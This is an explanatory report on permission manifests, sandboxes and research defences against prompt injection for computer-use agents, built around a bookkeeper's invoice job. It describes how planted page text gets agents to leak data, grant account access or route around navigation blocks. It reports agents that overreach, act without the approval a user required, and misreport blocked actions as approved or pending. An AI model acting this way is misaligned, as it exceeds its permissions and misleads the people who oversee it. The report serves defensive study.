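Suppose the bookkeeper's everyday browser is signed in to 20 sites, and an unrestricted agent can read and write on all of them. Planted text could make the agent copy data from any of the 20 sites to any of the other 19, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible routes. If the agent can instead read only three origins and write to only one of them, data can pass only from the two read-only origins to the writable one, which leaves two routes.

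More generally, an agent that can read *r* origins and write to *w* of them has *w* × (*r* − 1) routes between sites. If reading and writing shared a single list, as in Cua's format, all three origins would be writable and there would be six routes instead of two. Separate read and write sets, as in Google's design for Chrome, therefore reduce the number of routes even when the list is short.

Agents do carry data along these routes. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled private data on one page and then visited a page with planted text on another origin. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the data to the second page in 99 of 150 runs. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, copied banking data to an imitation Reddit page in 27% of runs and to an imitation Google Form in every run.

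Wang and colleagues found that an agent can leak data even without an attacker. When a page displayed another site's content in a frame and the user asked BrowserOS to fill a text box with a summary of the whole page, the agent always included the other site's data. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no planted text.

The count gives a route from the bank to a public forum the same weight as one from a weather site to a notes app. It also leaves out desktop apps and anything that happens within a single site. The portal manifest lists one origin, so it allows no routes between websites, but the same model also operates the spreadsheet. The job only requires moving data from the portal to the spreadsheet, but the model can also move data from the spreadsheet to the portal.

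### A site that carries the text and accepts the data

If a supplier's portal lets customers post comments or send messages, an attacker could plant text there that gets the agent to post private data on the portal, without leaving the permitted origin. In a demonstration that Hossen cites, an agentic browser asked to summarise a public page took a one-time password from the user's mailbox and posted it on that page.

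If the agent only has to read such a page, the simplest remedy is to make the page read-only. If it has to read and write on the same site, something has to distinguish one part of the site from another.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that records the origin of everything the agent reads and asks for the user's approval before any of it goes to a different origin. It stopped the leaks in their tests and added only 2% to 6% to the running time. But it doesn't ask for approval when data stays on one site, and when the agent runs unattended, no user is there to respond.

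*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SOPGuard on 28 linked websites, with attacks both within and between sites. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test was deliberately severe: once a model had read a planted instruction, the researchers replaced its next actions with the attacker's. The success rates therefore measure how well SOPGuard contains an agent that has already been hijacked.

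Their own design, SPIDES, tracks data by page element instead of by site. The site's operator labels each element to show whether its content is trustworthy and who may read it. On the supplier's portal, the menus might be labelled trustworthy, a customer's comment untrustworthy, and a saved bank account readable only by the user and the portal.

The agent initially sees a placeholder wherever a page contains untrustworthy or confidential content. It can pass the hidden content to a second model that has no tools, which returns its answer as another placeholder. It can also request the content itself, but SPIDES treats everything the agent does afterwards as influenced by that content.

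SPIDES applies two rules based on these labels. On a site the user trusts, the agent can click, navigate or submit a form only if no untrustworthy content has influenced the action. An action that only sends data, such as filling in a form without submitting it, can also go ahead if the destination is an authorised reader of that data. SPIDES asks the user about anything else.

None of the 56 attacks succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested, and the agents completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. The estimated model cost per task was $0.37 to $1.42, about twice that of an unprotected agent. The agents also needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so many unattended runs would stall or fail. The bookkeeper also depends on the portal's operator to supply the labels, and a wrong label either exposes data or blocks legitimate work.

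*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labels by having a model work out which parts of a page to trust. Planted text could mislead that model too, so Prismata limits this risk by controlling how much of the page the model sees for each decision.

For each button or field, the model receives only the user's task and the chain of page elements that contain that control, so text planted elsewhere on the page cannot affect its decision about the control. A second check works down the page and classifies each section before reading its contents. If it reaches a heading such as "Customer reviews", it assigns the lower level of trust to everything under that heading. Ordinary software then hides the parts the task does not need and rejects clicks on controls outside the task's scope.

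This approach depends on how real pages are built. Villa and colleagues examined about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from popular sites and found that only 1.2% contained a control an agent could use. In about 0.1% of cases, such a control had no heading or other cue before it, which left the model exposed to planted text when it made its decision.

Prismata reduced the average success rate of attacks using three kinds of malicious pop-up from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. The evidence on attacks that change a user's account is much weaker, because the only one reported succeeded just once in 21 attempts even without Prismata.

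For the invoice job, Prismata might disable the portal's message form and account settings but leave the download buttons working. Prismata cannot stop an attack that uses only actions the task allows. If the bookkeeper asked the agent to choose a supplier from customer reviews, a fake review could still influence the choice.

### A permitted app that can run anything

Listing a terminal in a manifest gives the agent access to far more than one app. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes command execution as the broadest permission a coding agent can have. An unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets and install software, all with the user's privileges. A file manager gives nearly as much access to anything stored on the computer. Many spreadsheet apps can also run macros, which are small programs stored with a document, so even the bookkeeper's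 second manifest may allow more than it appears to.

The first remedy is to leave such apps out of the manifest. If the job needs to run commands, the runtime can permit specific ones. Bouras and colleagues' CapScope system breaks a command line into its parts and checks each one, so permission to run a project's tests does not also permit a second command added to the same line.

Even a permitted command can be dangerous. Running a project's tests also runs the project's own code, which an attacker may have changed. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that an operating-system sandbox is still needed to limit what a permitted program does once it starts.

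CapScope also gives each agent its own permissions. In its test, one agent coordinated the repair of a small program, a second ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth checked the result. The researchers planted instructions to take an action that looked ordinary but that the repair did not need, such as writing to a project file. They compared four ways of setting permissions, with 75 runs of each.

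| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for this task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The third row is closest to a session manifest, and its result is discouraging. A shared policy has to allow code edits, so it also allows them from the agent that has just read the planted text. The attacks were a hard test for such a policy because they imitated normal work on the project. The policy would do better against a request to contact an unfamiliar site.

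Separate permissions did not make the agents harder to mislead. An agent still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but usually lacked permission to carry it out. All three failures began with text in an instruction file that the coordinator loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions that were broader than a subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced how the coordinator described the subtask. The extra time came partly from blocked agents trying again.

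The study used one model and five small repairs, but its main idea would suit the invoice job. One model currently uses both of the bookkeeper's runtimes. Instead, a separate agent could read the invoices and pass on only the supplier name, date and amount in a fixed format. The agent operating the spreadsheet would then never see the planted instructions, although it could still receive a false amount.

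### Redirects and runtimes without a manifest

When a page redirects the browser after a permitted click, Cua's driver can refuse only the agent's next call. By then, the browser has already contacted the new site.

The damage from that one request is usually limited. An attacker who can plant only text and links has to write each link's address before the agent reads the accounts, so the address cannot contain them. The attacker could still learn from the visit that an agent had followed the link. The visit could also trigger a change on a badly designed site where the user is signed in, because the browser sends the user's cookies with the request.

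Blocking an agent's navigation tool is not enough to keep it off a site. In a preliminary test, *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent barred from going directly to a site could reach it by using a search engine and clicking the result. CELLMATE therefore checks the HTTP requests a browser sends to websites, whether a click, a typed address or a redirect caused them, and stops the browser from contacting any destination that is not permitted.

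Requests also reveal more about an action than clicks do, because a request may be recognisable as an order, a deletion or a new login key. CELLMATE relies on each site's developers, or another trusted party, to publish a list of the important requests and what each one does. A model selects suitable policies from a prepared set, and the user confirms them before the agent starts.

Meng and colleagues tested this on GitLab, a site for managing code. Their scripts carried out 12 attacks directly, as if planted text had taken complete control of the agent. The task allowed only reading and writing issues, which are posts about bugs and other work. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks and added 7% to 15% to page load times.

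The method also has gaps. It does not cover WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. The policy has to permit the outside hosts from which sites load images and other material, and in the paper's Amazon example these include an advertising domain.

Cua warns of a larger gap, where a second runtime with no manifest can type into the restricted browser. An agent with terminal access could presumably start such a runtime itself.

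The remedy is to limit every tool the agent can reach. The bookkeeper should give each runtime its own manifest, keep full-screen control off and remove any command-line tool that came with the agent. Cua can display a hash, or short fingerprint, of each policy file it has loaded, so a startup script could check for unexpected changes. These measures don't restrict other programs running under the same user account. A separate account or a virtual machine would be a stronger boundary if it didn't share the bookkeeper's files or sign-ins.

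### A permitted action with the wrong recipient

The hardest misuse to prevent is an action that the job may need, on a site the manifest permits, but with the wrong details. An agent allowed to send an email might choose the wrong recipient, and one allowed to connect software to an account might connect the attacker's software.

Hossen tested this in experiments published in October 2026. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to summarise a page, and text on the page sent the agent to a consent screen where another company's software was requesting access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied a web address to receive the account's future billing events.

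With no defence in place, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 granted the access or registered the address in all 73 attack runs. When harmless text replaced the planted text, the agents attempted neither action in any of 92 runs. The agents' browser could visit only the sites in the test, but this list of permitted origins did not stop the attacks because the harmful action took place on a listed site.

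Hossen then added an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the planted text as untrusted and used standard consent wording. Testing only on those earlier pages would have made the instruction seem much more protective than it was.

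The defence that worked was a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives the exact values that the user's task authorises, such as the name of the software and the account, or the address to register. When an approval arrives, the service compares it with those values. A request for a summary authorises no approvals, so the service rejects any the agent sends.

The agents were misled just as often with this check in place. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs and often tried again, making 103 requests in total. The service rejected every request. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs where the user had named it in the task.

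The check has to cover every important value. In another test, the task named one account and the page requested access to a similarly named one. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each approval. A check on the software's name alone would have accepted those approvals. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and sent no approval in any of its eight runs.

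Blocking the approval did not stop the planted text from influencing what the agent told the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs where the service blocked the approval, the agent listed approving the access as a next step in its final report. In two more, it reported that the access had been approved. A bookkeeper who trusted such a report in the morning might grant the access personally, and the service would have no basis for blocking it. The service should tell the user directly what it blocked.

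The testbed was simpler than real services. Hossen ran the server, which required no login and asked for no further confirmation before an approval. The main evaluation covered two models and one planted note per scenario, with at most ten runs per combination. The attack succeeded less consistently with other models and wordings, and in one combination it always failed. The service also received the authorised values directly. A real service would need a secure way to receive them and to recognise that an agent was using the account. Turning a loosely worded request into exact values is a separate problem, and mistakes would block wanted actions or permit unwanted ones.

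### Limits on the values themselves

Few services offer such a check today, so the bookkeeper may have to rely on limits closer to the agent. Cua's policy files can restrict the values in a call by setting a maximum number, a maximum text length, a required pattern or a list of permitted values. This works well when the call contains the important value, such as an address that the agent opens. A click on "Confirm" does not include the payee, so a policy cannot use the payee to decide whether to allow the click.

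CELLMATE can limit the resulting request. In one of its examples, the agent can place an Amazon order only if the total is $50 or less. That rule alone would allow two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count requests and permit only one. It does not examine everything a permitted request contains. If the agent is allowed to comment on GitLab issues, CELLMATE cannot stop it from putting private data in a comment.

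Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, present CSAgent, which limits the same function with different rules depending on what the user wants. If the user names a file to delete, a rule can check that the agent has chosen that file. If the user asks for a general clean-up, a rule can check that a backup exists.

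For apps that the agent operates by clicking, CSAgent's tools examine the app's code to find which function each control triggers. CSAgent blocked more than 99.56% of attacks across three benchmarks, with a 5.42% loss of utility and 1.99% more delay. Its protection depends on the quality of the rules, which developers prepare in advance, and on a model correctly identifying the user's intention when the task begins.

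Neither a cap nor a fixed rule records where a value came from. This matters for the bookkeeper because an invoice may supply the amount to pay but should not be able to change the account that receives the money. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction with a system called PACT, which gives each part of a call a role, such as content, destination, command or password, and sets which sources may supply it. If a user asks the agent to email a summary of a web page to their boss, the page can determine the body of the email but not the recipient.

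When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct source of every value, PACT completed all the legitimate tasks in their diagnostic tests and blocked all the attacks. They also tested PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test approval cards, with software inferring the roles and sources. PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38% to 46% of their tasks. In a separate check on 20 real tools, the software identified 87% of the roles and 77% of the sources correctly.

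PACT needs calls with named parts, such as "recipient" and "body", so it would be hard to use with an agent that fills in a payment form by clicking and typing. It also does not check whether permitted content is true or harmful. SPIDES identifies authorised readers by site, so its labels may not distinguish between two people who use the same messaging site.

### Which planted requests could succeed?

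The bookkeeper's manifests would stop a request to open the bank's website, even though the same Chrome profile is signed in there, because the bank is not on the origin list. They would also stop a request to write a message in the portal's contact form, because the portal manifest has no typing tool. Requests that use only what the manifests permit could still succeed.

| Planted request | Why the manifests allow it | What would close the gap |
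|---|---|---|
| Approve another company's access to the portal account | The agent can click anything on the portal | An account with read-only rights, or a check by the portal |
| Open a portal address that has account figures in it | The manifest checks only the origin | A policy that restricts the full address |
| Share the accounts from inside the spreadsheet app | The agent can use every feature of the app | An app with no sharing feature or network access |
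| Save a copy in a folder that other people can see | The app writes the file, not the driver | A sandbox that limits where the app can write |
| Enter a false amount or bank account number | The driver does not compare entries with the invoice | A check against the bookkeeper's own records |

Sharing from the spreadsheet app is the most direct way to leak the accounts. Even if a policy stopped the agent from typing an email address, the app might suggest recent contacts, and the agent could click one. Removing the feature is safer than blocking each way of using it. The portal address is a smaller risk because the figures would reach the supplier's server, and an attacker would need access to that server's records to read them.

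An attacker could supply the false bank account number without giving the agent any instruction, by printing it on an otherwise normal invoice. The agent would copy it as part of the job, and no limit on apps or sites would catch that. The bookkeeper should pay only accounts already in the supplier records, and confirm any change with the supplier using contact details that did not come from the invoice.

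## Who writes the manifest, and do rules set in advance protect better?

The two manifests for the invoice job run to about 50 lines. To write them, the bookkeeper had to know which browser tools to leave out and why the spreadsheet app needs its own runtime. An easier format would let people set rules in everyday terms, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". Yan tested such rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* and found that people who wrote them blocked less overreach than people who answered a prompt for every action.

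### A simulated day with 18 actions

In August 2026, Yan recruited US residents who did not work in software and analysed results from 113 of them. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day. The assistant had to sort out an inbox and calendar, get its user to the airport and finish planning a trip.

These goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

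Participants supervised the day in one of three ways:

- The first group allowed or denied every action.
- The second group had help from a model, which let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant.
- The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

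| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's statistical model, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap with the automated-review group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by writing rules was not statistically reliable either. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

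The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them, so the 53.9% does not measure how well the model identified overreach.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

Of the 140 rules the third group wrote, 114 were "Ask me first". Only the other 26 settled anything in advance, 16 with "Never" and 10 with "Do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "Ask me first" for all four categories.

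Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and automatic rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran.

These participants approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did. When asked, they let the assistant read private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% in the group that saw every prompt. Selection explains part of this difference, since the people most opposed to such access had presumably chosen "Never" and saw no prompt. But even counting the actions that "Never" blocked, 60% of overreaching actions in this group went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Some may have taken a prompt as a sign that their rule was working and looked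 less closely at the request.

People's reluctance to set firm rules is understandable. One spending rule had to cover both the ride to the airport, which the user needed, and the lounge pass, which nobody had requested. For private information, "Never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, yet 23 of the 35 chose "Ask me first". They were writing a general rule without knowing what would come up that day.

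Yan calls this a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they wanted an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "Never" later received a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and no real money or data was at stake. Yan initially assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited only for the group with rules to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 people recruited originally, the gap with the first group was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The overreach came from the assistant itself, not from prompt injection, so the results do not show how people would handle a planted request that resembled part of the task.

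### If every "ask" had meant "deny"

A manifest has no "Ask me first" option, because the runtime denies anything not on the list. Yan's counts are enough for a rough estimate of what would have happened if the assistant's runtime had treated every "ask" as a denial.

The runtime would have refused the 199 overreach actions that triggered prompts as well as the 31 that "Never" rules blocked, for a total of 230 of 245 (94%). But it would also have refused half of the required actions (193 of 385), because the same rules sent 182 of them to prompts and blocked another 11. Anyone who had chosen "Ask me first" throughout would have lost 6 of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

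This calculation uses rules that people wrote under different conditions, and Yan did not test it. Without the middle option, participants might have chosen "Do it automatically" more often and so allowed more overreach.

The automated reviewer does better by the same calculation. If the runtime had denied every action the reviewer flagged, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions and refused only three of the 11 required ones: the ride, moving a promotional email to the bin and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The reviewer had an advantage because it saw the task and judged each action separately. However, it judged only 18 actions, all plainly described, and the reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested with vague requests did far worse.

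A manifest can also be more specific than four categories. The day required one purchase from one company and messages to three people. A list naming that company and those people would have permitted the necessary spending and messages, but not the insurance, the lounge pass or the public post. But someone would have had to know all the names the evening before. The bookkeeper could write such a list more easily, because the invoice job is nearly the same every night.

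A list of apps would separate the actions less well, because the assistant needs a messaging app to contact the user's roommate, and the same app may hold private messages that the assistant has no reason to read.

### From plain words to enforceable rules

Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" requires identifying which tools can delete things. Yan also built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses Claude Sonnet 5 to label each tool by its possible consequences. The model bases each label on the tool's name, description and input format, without access to its code.

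Three people labelled 120 tools to compare with the model's labels. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model's main label matched the people's 90% of the time, but its full set of action labels matched only 69% of the time, which matters when a tool can both read and delete.

Yan then simulated a "Never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

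The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates might be lower in ordinary use. Yan did not test tools whose developers had written misleading descriptions, which might raise the error rates. These errors did not affect the experiment with people, where a researcher had checked every label in advance.

Labelling each tool would help even less with an agent that works by clicking. Cua's `click` tool can spend money, send, publish or delete, depending on the button underneath. Writing a rule about consequences requires knowing what each button does, and the app's developer is more likely to know that than its user.

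### Who else can write the rules?

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary between users, and classifies each by how it arrives at the rules it enforces. Nine can use the user's rules exactly as given, and two translate them with ordinary software. Four use a model to compile the user's stated rules into a more formal version. Seven predict the rules from the user's request or other context. One system uses three of these methods, and another stores no rules.

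Predicting rules leaves more to the model than compiling them. If the bookkeeper writes "use only the supplier's portal and never send email", the model can compile that instruction into a manifest. If the bookkeeper writes only "process tonight's invoices", the model has to predict that the job needs the portal but not email.

In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a user can ask the system to grant access to a calendar for July, and a model turns the sentence into a formal permission. The user can review and edit it before it takes effect. This suits someone who could check a manifest but not write one, provided the formal version is readable enough for them to spot a mistake.

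A model can also predict permissions from a user's earlier choices, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Yan's results suggest caution, because participants answered two questions about each category before the day began, and their two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases. A system that had seen only one answer could easily have predicted the other wrongly.

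In a workplace, an administrator can write rules that apply to everyone, but the administrator knows only which systems a bookkeeper's role requires, not what tonight's task is. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan therefore proposes three sources of rules: an upper limit for each role, a classifier that narrows it for the current task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. Such a ban could stop an agent from having access to confidential accounts and outgoing email at the same time, even if the role allows both.

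Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in these 21 systems: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. None of the systems had all three.

### A model that can tighten the rules but not loosen them

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. The model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, then lists the tools the task needs and the values the agent may give them. It does this before the agent has read any outside material, so planted text cannot influence the first version of the rules. The software then checks every call and blocks anything the rules do not allow.

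For some tasks, the initial rules cannot be complete. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in a colleague's email. The agent has to open the email before it learns that the jobs include reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules during the task. But the model may already have read planted text that could lead it to add a tool for the attacker's purposes.

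To prevent this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *A(P′)* the set that the proposed rules *P′* would allow. The new rules take effect automatically only if:

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The solver must show that the new rules allow no call that the old ones forbid. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient passes this test, but adding a tool for sending email fails it and needs separate approval. The user can decide each request individually or configure Progent to approve or deny them all.

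Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of the rules.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First version of the rules, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, with a person reviewing the first version and every expansion | 0% |

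The second row, the closest to a fixed manifest, accounts for most of the improvement. Updates reduced the rate further even when Progent approved every expansion, because only 6% of updates were expansions and the rest left the rules unchanged or tightened them. The 0% result depended on a person removing every inappropriate rule, and most of Yan's participants were less careful than that.

An unattended job could use the setting that denies all expansions. That setting let fewer attacks through than automatic approval, but under it the agent could not finish a task like the one in the email example.

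The solver can establish that permissions have not grown, but not that the initial permissions were right. If the first version lets the agent email anyone, planted text can determine the recipient without expanding those permissions. Progent also relies on tool calls with named values, and Shi and colleagues say it cannot yet protect agents that click on a screen.

Progent can combine these rules with permanent ones from an organisation, a developer or a user, in order of priority. Permanent bans and permissions both override the task's rules. Once a higher-priority rule has explicitly allowed a call, Progent does not check the task's rules. In Cua's runtime, by contrast, every layer must allow a call.

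### Rules that come with the app

CSAgent, the system that applies different rules to the same function depending on what the user wants, moves the work of writing rules to each app's developers, who usually write them with a model's help before anyone uses the app. The rules are organised first by function and then by the user's likely intention.

For example, if a user wants to send a new email, the rule for sending can require that the user supplied the recipients. If the user has asked for automatic replies, another rule can check that the original message is not spam and that the reply contains nothing sensitive. When a task begins, a model chooses the prepared intention that fits the request. CSAgent then checks the matching rule before each function runs.

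Writing rules in advance spares users from reading many rules. Gong and colleagues generated an average of 150 for each Android app they tested. It also avoids differences between users' rules. When Gong and colleagues had a model write rules repeatedly for the same functions, the average similarity score was only 0.76 out of 1, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 46.6% to 0%, but it also blocked legitimate work. Under attack, the agent completed 54% of its tasks without CSAgent and 42% with it. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 65% to 18%. The paper's introduction gives an average utility loss of 5.42%, but its evaluation section gives 15.58% for the first version of the rules.

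Gong and colleagues then had a model revise the rules using logs from the tests. After an average of 7.25 rounds of revision per app, the agent again completed 54% of tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. This shows that better rules can recover much of the lost work. But the logs and the final scores came from the same benchmark, so the revised rules might not do as well on unfamiliar tasks.

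The results also depend on which sources count as trustworthy. In the tests, CSAgent treated local files and calendars as trusted, but not websites or email. The planted invoice comes from a website and then becomes a local file, so with those settings CSAgent might treat its contents as trusted.

### How much should the user decide?

Progent and CSAgent both reduce the number of decisions a user has to make, but some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for details of a family reunion. Neither an app's developer nor a model can necessarily tell whether the sender is a relative.

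Janus is a test system for comparing ways to involve the user. It consists of an agent that can work with different permission designs and a program that runs the comparisons automatically. Brigham and colleagues built six "permission assistants" that each involve the user differently, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

User input could make the agent much safer, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding. But no design was best in every situation, and the results depended on whether the simulated users tired of prompts. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's account, a rule that suited the first case did not always suit a later one, which is also the weakness of "Always allow".

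Janus simulates its users, so it can show how a design responds to tired or careless answers but not how often real people give them. Yan's experiment measured real people's decisions, but it compared only three designs over one scripted day.

### Changing a rule and finding out what it does

A user who finds a bad rule needs to be able to remove it. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them, and two of those six allow changes only between sessions. Another two, including CSAgent, adjust their rules in response to users' decisions but give users no way to prevent or undo those changes.

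In *AC4A*, deleting a permission does not always remove the access it gave the agent. If another permission overlaps with it, the agent keeps whatever that one still covers, and the user is responsible for noticing.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products generally gave users more ways to change permissions than the research systems did, but they had gaps.

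In Claude Cowork, they could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. The only remedies they found were operating-system controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking for approval, although ChatGPT's chat mode asked before using the same account.

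The Claude chatbot had a clearer setting, but did not always follow it. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They think a model treated the request as implied consent. Claude's own explanation is consistent with this, but a model's account of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked and could not turn off the exception.

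These were black-box tests of products that change often, so some of the gaps may have closed. Codex was more transparent. Its automated review was off by default and users could see when it was on, though they could not choose which tools it covered.

A permission can also remain in use after the reason for it is gone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, an approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority when an agent's change takes effect, since the agent may have read the approval much earlier. For the invoice job, a manifest that the bookkeeper approved in March should stop permitting the old portal once the firm changes suppliers.

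### Too narrow and too broad

A manifest is likely to grow over time, because people tend to correct rules that are too narrow and leave those that are too broad. If the manifest omits a site the job needs, the bookkeeper finds an error in the morning. An unneeded site causes no error, so nobody has a reason to look at the list.

A rule can be too loose and too strict at once. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that chooses whole tools for a task but ignores the values the agent gives them. With that defence, the agent completed less work and more attacks succeeded than with Progent. If the task needs email, permitting the whole tool lets the agent write to a stranger, while blocking it stops the agent from writing to the accountant. Yan's spending category had the same problem with the ride and the lounge pass. Making such a rule stricter or looser reduces one error but increases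 the other, whereas adding a recipient, payee or amount can reduce both.

More detailed rules take more work to write and go out of date sooner. Software could learn the details from what users approve. CSAgent's revision process, for example, treats a user's decision to override a block as a sign that the rule may be too strict, which is reasonable if users override blocks only for good reasons. But Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their own rules referred to them for approval, so a system that learned from those answers would have loosened the rules that most needed to hold. Yan suggests a safer approach in which software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a rule for that recipient alone, which the user would have to confirm.

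Software can also use records of what the agent did. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from a company that sells network security services, recommends reviewing permissions against recorded activity to find those that are too broad or too narrow. After a month of invoice runs, the bookkeeper could remove any tool the agent had never used. The record would be less useful for the tools the agent uses every night. The spreadsheet runtime needs `click` to enter the totals, so the record would show that the agent uses `click` regularly, but not that the same permission also lets it share the file.

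## What protection is left when consent is switched off?

Bypass mode spares the user from maintaining a manifest and answering prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode. The company does not say how many of those ran on a spare or isolated machine, where a mistake would do less harm.

### What each setting turns off

Vendors give these settings alarming names, such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but the settings differ in what they remove.

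| Setting | Turns off | Still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Prompts, automated review and the guard on configuration files | The user's deny and ask rules, and a check on deleting critical folders |
| Codex, Full Access | Prompts and the sandbox | Limits from the operating system or a container |
| Cua, "unrestricted" | Cua's approval checks | Fixed prohibitions, policy files and any manifest |
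| Hermes, YOLO | Hermes's prompts and any manifest | Blocks on a few shortcuts and typed commands |

When consent is switched off in Claude Code, the agent can write to files that other modes protect, such as its own configuration and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens. If planted text leads the agent to change one of these files, the change could outlast the session. Rules that require Claude Code to ask for approval still trigger a prompt, or a denial if the run has no user interface.

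An earlier version of Anthropic's guide *Choose a permission mode* lists deleting a critical folder among the actions that no mode approves automatically. The check looks for two deletion commands, but Anthropic warns that it can miss some uses of them and that other commands can delete the same folders. Users can now turn off even this check in bypass mode with the launch setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

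Bypass mode is at least hard to enter by accident. The user has to enable it at launch and accept a warning the first time. On Macs and Linux, Claude Code will not start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. A project's own settings file cannot turn the mode on, which matters because the user may have downloaded the project from a stranger.

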